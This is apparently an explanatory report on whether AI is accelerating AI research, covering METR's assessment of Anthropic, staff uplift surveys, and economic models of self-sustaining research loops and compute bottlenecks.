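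By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest users, the top tenth, were using more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that the median was only about $150 until late July and guessed that staff then gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. For every day of human work, the research organisation's agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. An agent can run all day without producing anything useful, so this figure doesn't measure "research output", as Kahn calls it.

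OpenAI also sorted its agents' work into six phases from an Epoch AI classification: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every kind of work had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

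That fraction probably understates how much planning researchers delegate, because OpenAI measured it in tokens. "Repeat the test on a larger model" is seven words, while the program that carries it out may have thousands of lines. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Its agents also often need help with work that someone else has planned. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

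OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Better coding agents are one likely reason, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly. When OpenAI restricted experiments on Astra-class models that month as a safety measure, those models' share of the chips in one set of training workloads fell by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, which suggests that researchers had other useful experiments waiting for chips.

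### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of what the public knows about progress inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves, as Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the main exception. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to investigate whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

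Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment under the arrangement, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

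The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could date unreleased models by the day most employees gained access to them. The unreleased models matter because a single jump with Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress, could also explain the scores of the public models alone.

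| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The interval in the second row is wider because the result also depends on assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. According to METR, the figure in the third row could be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would exaggerate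 the later acceleration.

METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence that it could not publish, and most but not all of the team agreed with it. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far the result extends to more complex work. Newman and Lambert had the same worry about all such measures.

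The pace of AI progress can double without automation. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models. AI could do very little research then, so people produced a similar acceleration with a new way of training models. METR's comparison period starts at about the same time, so the recent doubling comes on top of the earlier acceleration.

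To attribute the new acceleration to AI, METR had to rule out other causes. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025 but guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration still present in October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

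Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the evidence most likely to show which skills AI was contributing.

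An earlier episode shows how much a company's wording can matter. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's public Risk Report in August described research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and said that exceeding 2 seemed plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

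### Staff surveys

Researchers' own estimates of their uplift are much higher. In a March 2026 survey, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was 4 times, and in informal Slack polls in October their estimates averaged about 12 times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought even 4 times was very unlikely, if it meant that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

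METR had criticised such surveys in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating R&D. METR called the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

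People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had little practice with the tools, unlike Anthropic's staff now, but the trial shows that people can mistake a slowdown for a speedup. METR therefore treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

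If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from larger training runs. Training compute has not been growing faster than before, so algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. If they normally account for two-thirds of progress, as Redwood Research estimates, they must now be improving 2.5 times as fast, because ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. If they normally account for half, they must be improving three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times, which allows for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.
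2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiment compute. Cotra gives the two equal weight, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Going 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month, and after several months Cotra puts the requirement at roughly 10 times.

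Cotra notes that the result is close to the 12 times in the Slack polls. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR has a low opinion of the polls and the calculation magnifies errors. With METR's low figure of 1.3 in place of 2, and algorithms supplying two-thirds of progress, the first two steps give an uplift of about 2. With the high figure of 3, they give 16. Cotra accepts that the true value could be substantially higher or lower than 10.

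Greenblatt's earlier forecast is still a reason to take the calculation seriously. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate therefore surprised a careful forecaster who had doubted claims of large uplift.

### The part played by experiment compute

Cotra's second step assumes that labour accounts for all of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic also had good reason to increase experiment compute, because researchers who can code up many more ideas need more machines to test them. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a sensible company will also give them K times the experiment compute they would otherwise have had.

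With the exponents from Redwood Research's formula, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, progress then rises by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. Labour therefore gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, which reduces AI's share to 44% and assigns the other 36% to experiment compute. If progress doubled, AI's own contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.36 times (2^0.44) instead of 1.74 (2^0.8).

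The change has an even larger effect on Cotra's result. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast through labour alone, labour has to rise 6.25-fold. If experiment compute also rises 2.5-fold, labour has to rise only 2.5-fold, the same as Kwa's estimate of the uplift from coding agents.

METR's statement about training compute does not settle the matter, since a company can run many more experiments without growing its final training runs any faster. But Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, and chips are scarce, so using more of them for experiments leaves fewer for training models or serving customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports Tadepalli's reply that this scarcity would raise AI's share to 80% only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling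 of the amount. Tadepalli also doubts that Anthropic was simply slow to move its chips, because AI's share would reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year.

If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too, and METR's 80% could still be right. But only AI's direct contribution helps show which skills it has, because the extra chips would have helped in the same way if the researchers had become faster for any other reason.

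### Coding or taste

Whether coding alone could explain the doubling depends on which of these accounts is closer to the truth. The table uses Kwa's formula to show how many times faster coding would have to be, if it used to take half of researchers' time and AI helped with nothing else:

| Labour uplift required | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (experiment compute grew as well) | 14 | 6 | 4 |
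| 6.25 times (labour alone) | Impossible | 39 | 12 |
| 10 times (labour alone, with discoveries getting harder) | Impossible | 100 | 19 |

Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies that coding became about 23, 8 or 5 times as fast, depending on σ. That is enough for the top row in every column but too little for the rest of the table. The 45-fold increase would be enough for most of the other possible cases, but only if the new lines were as valuable as the old ones, which Anthropic doubts. The doubling of programmers' speed that Kokotajlo estimated in August would not be enough for any row. Faster coding and more experiment compute could together have doubled progress, so a doubling does not show that AI has automated research taste. A tenfold labour uplift would be much harder to explain unless AI also helped decide what to do.

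The researchers' descriptions of their work fit the top row better. Anthropic wrote in April that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another, quoted by Barlark, was "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". If AI were already supplying many first-rate ideas, that researcher would presumably be limited only by compute.

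AI probably contributes some judgement. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 designed and interpreted experiments about as well as the best experts or better, and Anthropic's staff presumably use that ability at least sometimes. A researcher who asks Claude to find out why a training run failed is delegating some of the interpretation along with the debugging. Neither company's figures separate interpretation from debugging.

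METR found that, as of October 2026, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", early indications that such contributions might come soon.

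## Whether the loop can sustain itself while people still do part of the work

Faster coding could double a company's rate of progress even if people still chose every experiment. Progress that keeps accelerating is harder to get, because the work left to people holds research back more with each improvement in AI. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 90% of the work in every project and people do the other 10%, the gains shrink quickly:

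| Speed of AI's part | Speed of research as a whole | Gain from the latest tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 1.1 times |

The first tenfold improvement is valuable by itself, but the third adds almost nothing, and by then discoveries are harder to find. A company whose AI lacks one necessary skill can therefore get a large one-time speed-up, but its self-improvement loop gradually slows down.

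### The threshold once AI does all the research

A loop can slow down even when AI does all the work, because each improvement takes more research than the one before. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare this rising difficulty with the growth of the AI workforce. Their parameter r is the number of times software doubles each time the total research done to date doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when the researchers have improved by an equally useful amount.

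If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are there to do it, so doublings arrive at a steady rate. Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days:

- **With r = 0.7**, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or 2.7, for software to double. Each doubling therefore takes 2.7 times as much research as the last. Twice the workforce does it in 1.35 times the time, so the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days.
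- **With r = 3**, the factor is 2^(1/3), or 1.26. Each doubling takes 0.63 times as long as the last, so the first five take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. On paper, infinitely many would fit into about 81 days, although physical limits would intervene.

A loop that falls short of the threshold can still bring a year of very rapid change. Even the first of these loops improves software about 30-fold within a year, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly as fast as leading AI systems improve now from better software and more hardware together.

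Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth in software efficiency by the growth in research effort. The central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson raised the overall range to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures miss many gains in ability. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and a software-only loop would not. The threshold lies well inside that range, and both adjustments are judgements. Eth and Davidson put the chance of self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware at 30% to 60%.

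Chan and colleagues cite newer central estimates of r that range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

### A threshold for today's models

Eth and Davidson's threshold applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derived a condition that people can test earlier. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability. The condition follows in four steps:

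1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the staff and computing power devoted to research have also roughly tripled. Each doubling of research effort has therefore gone with about one doubling of efficiency.
2. Doubling a model's training compute raises its score by about 4.5 ECI points. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms should have the same effect.
3. The next doubling of efficiency will need twice the research effort. For the loop to pay for itself, a model that is 4.5 points better must therefore double the company's research effort.
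4. Doubling over 4.5 points means growth of ln 2 / 4.5, or about 0.154, per point.

Economists call this number an elasticity. It means that each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by a little over 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so that upgrade alone would have had to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with a rough estimate of what AI has contributed so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of that period and, based on Anthropic's staff survey, a fourfold uplift at the end. That gives ln 4 / 16, or about 0.09 per point, well short of the 0.154 threshold. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Meeting the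 threshold would have required about a twelvefold uplift over those 16 points.

But the average doesn't show whether the effect changed along the way. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the figure for those points would be 0.17, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

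The threshold is uncertain too. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A later estimate for all of training is tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, that rate would lower the threshold to about 0.07, and even the 0.09 estimate would exceed it. But OpenAI's use of computing power for internal coding agents has grown so quickly that research inputs may now be more than tripling, which would raise the threshold. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note with the same title, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

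A loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it because AI lacks some of the necessary skills. Suppose half the cost of training depends on low-level code and half on the design of the network, and AI can improve only the code. Even if AI eliminated the half that depends on code, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check.

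### Adding research taste

In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, better AI helps only by doing more research per unit of computing power spent running it. Jaffe and Sherburn pointed out that it can also make each experiment more informative, which is what TasteVal measures. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, compared with every 15.7 points before. The recent exponential growth rate is therefore ln 2 / 4.6, or about 0.151 per point.

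By itself, this almost equals the 0.154 that the loop needs. But better taste improves only the part of the budget that pays for experiments, and only if AI directs them. The condition for a self-sustaining loop becomes

γ × (share spent on running AI researchers) + 0.151 × (share spent on experiments) > 0.154

Here γ is the gain in an AI researcher's value from each ECI point. At a γ of 0.2, for example, 100 copies of a model are worth about 122 copies of one that scores a point lower. Cunningham and colleagues give a range of 0.15 to 0.3, which comes from older studies of other tasks. Spending on people adds nothing to the left side of the formula, so the rest of the budget has to make up for it:

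| People | Experiments | AI researchers | γ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.16 |
| None | 90% | 10% | 0.18 |
| A third | 10% | 57% | 0.24 |
| A third | 30% | 37% | 0.30 |
| A third | 50% | 17% | 0.47 |

In a fully automated company, the loop sustains itself across most of the plausible range of γ. If a third of spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

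The last row is probably closest to how AI companies have operated. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model and that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If people take a third of the budget, experiments 60% and AI researchers the rest, the left side of the formula is only 0.11 even when γ is 0.3. The share spent on AI researchers is rising quickly, but extra spending on them may produce smaller gains than the formula assumes. When METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

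### The AI Futures Model with measured taste

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Model, in which taste multiplies the value of experiments. They started from Kokotajlo's settings of August 2026, under which taste doubles about every 8 ECI points, and changed that to 4.6:

| Result of 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
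| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |

These percentages describe the behaviour of a model with particular settings, and Jaffe and Sherburn call both calculations naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. They depend on the following assumptions:

- **Both calculations:** taste improves as quickly per ECI point in a leading company's research as in TasteVal, where each task uses one chip and has a clear score.
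- **The AI Futures Model:** the recent trend continues throughout the forecast, skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at experiments, and Kokotajlo's other settings are right.
- **The economic condition:** γ does not already include the benefits of better taste, AI directs every experiment, no research money goes to people, and the other estimates by Cunningham and colleagues hold.

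TasteVal offers some support for the first assumption, because hiding the scores lowered the older and newer models' compute multipliers by similar proportions, though the test covered only two models. Both calculations depend on growth, not level, so a constant proportional loss would not affect them.

The assumption about choosing problems has less support, since the models in Kanke's test did not reliably pick the best of their own proposals. The economic condition also risks double counting, since choosing better experiments is presumably part of what makes an AI researcher worth more.

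The trend is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from one doubling every 3.1 ECI points to one every 8.8, so taste could add between 0.08 and 0.22 per point. At 0.22, the loop could sustain itself even with the spending in the table's last row, if γ were at least 0.25. At 0.08, a fully automated company that spent half its budget on experiments would need a γ of 0.23 to sustain the loop.

### A human share that keeps shrinking

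The calculations so far hold the human share of the work fixed, but AI is taking over more of the work every year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that a loop can sustain itself without being fully automated. The share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink fast enough that it never holds research back for long. AI also has to get more done per chip on the tasks it has already taken over, by enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research. Without that gain, a company only spreads the same amount of AI work over more tasks.

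To estimate how fast the human share of the work shrinks, Tadepalli assumed that an AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that take longer. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. If people did 40% of the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 16% and the next to about 6.5%.

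Tadepalli expresses both conditions so that, as with r, a value above 1 is enough. The shrinking human share scores 3.45, which passes easily. Efficiency scores only 1.07, because AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew almost as fast. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, the results were:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
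| Self-sustaining acceleration | 49% |
| Only efficiency improves too slowly | 37% |
| Only the human share shrinks too slowly | 7% |
| Both are too slow | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The more useful result is that uncertainty about efficiency matters more than uncertainty about all other inputs combined. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues has the same weakness, since a different estimate of algorithmic progress reversed its conclusion.

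This analysis suggests that missing skills are a smaller obstacle than slow gains in efficiency. But it assumes that a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a person. Choosing which of twenty experiments to run might take an expert ten minutes, and an AI that can write software for a week may still do it badly. If people had to keep doing tasks like that, their share of the work would stop shrinking.

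How soon this would stop the loop depends on σ, which in Tadepalli's model covers how well any research task, and not only coding, can stand in for another. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort could grow only this much:

| Work that only people can ever do | Fixed recipe (σ = 0) | Tadepalli's central value (σ = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| A third | 3 times | 17 times |
| 10% | 10 times | About 370 times |
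| 5% | 20 times | About 2,200 times |

If people permanently keep a share of the work, the loop eventually stops in every case. With a σ of 0.61 and a human share of 5%, it could still accelerate enormously before stopping. The 0.61 comes from a model of how AI might automate the whole economy, and nobody has measured σ for AI research. Tadepalli's range for σ is 0 to 0.83.

### Scarce experiment compute

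Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of the model, and a shortage of it might stop the loop even if the AI had every skill it needed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the argument for this before replying to it. The argument is that researchers need more and more experiments as discoveries get harder, and that once a company runs its experiments as well as possible, extra intelligence doesn't help and progress on a fixed number of chips slows down.

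Economists describe this kind of limit with a number, ρ, that measures how well labour can replace equipment. When ρ is below zero, scarce equipment caps the speed of progress however much labour there is. If labour and compute have equal weight, the cap is 0.5^(1/ρ):

| ρ | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 (Epoch AI's example, from US manufacturing) | 6 times |
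| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No maximum |

Forethought doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. Economists estimated ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to equipment changed by about a factor of two, while a self-improvement loop would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Forethought considers a cap below 10 implausible and thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would have little effect until late in the acceleration.

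The point about extrapolation is sound, but it is a reason to treat the factory figures as uninformative, not as too low. The claim about the cap rests on judgement and conversations with AI researchers. Several of the researchers interviewed in 2024 expected so little from 900 times the labour that they might have accepted a cap of about 6.

Forethought's strongest reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing, a company can train twice as many such models on the same chips. Sceptics answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and these don't come to need less computing because the largest models keep growing. Forethought responds that the number of these large experiments the world could run fell each year over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving.

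Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. They used data from 2014 to 2024 on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as the prices of each changed. The data imply that labour can easily replace computing power if progress depends on the total amount of computing, but can't replace it at all if progress depends on the number of experiments near the largest size. In the second case, a software-only explosion would require discoveries to get easier over time, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

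The study uses only 27 yearly observations and relies on the assumption that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. If that ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong. The study shows how much depends on whether small experiments predict the behaviour of large models, but it can't establish whether they do.

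A fixed supply of chips could stop the loop even if it set no absolute cap on progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers a formula like Redwood Research's, but with about two-thirds of the weight on compute. If only labour grows, the returns to research fall to about a third of their previous value, which is below the threshold of 1. Forethought's reply applies here too, because if experiments needed less compute, the effective compute input could grow along with labour.

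Better taste has a similar effect because it lets a company learn more from a fixed number of experiments. However, TasteVal's evidence for this comes from single-chip experiments, and nobody has published a similar comparison near the scale of the largest models.

Training compute could also limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large models much more than small ones, about 2.5 times a year for large models and 1.5 for small ones. If new algorithms help only when training runs grow, a company with fixed hardware would soon gain little from them, however good its AI researchers were. But companies may have found such algorithms because they were always planning larger runs. They have had little reason to look for methods that keep improving a model on the same amount of computing power.
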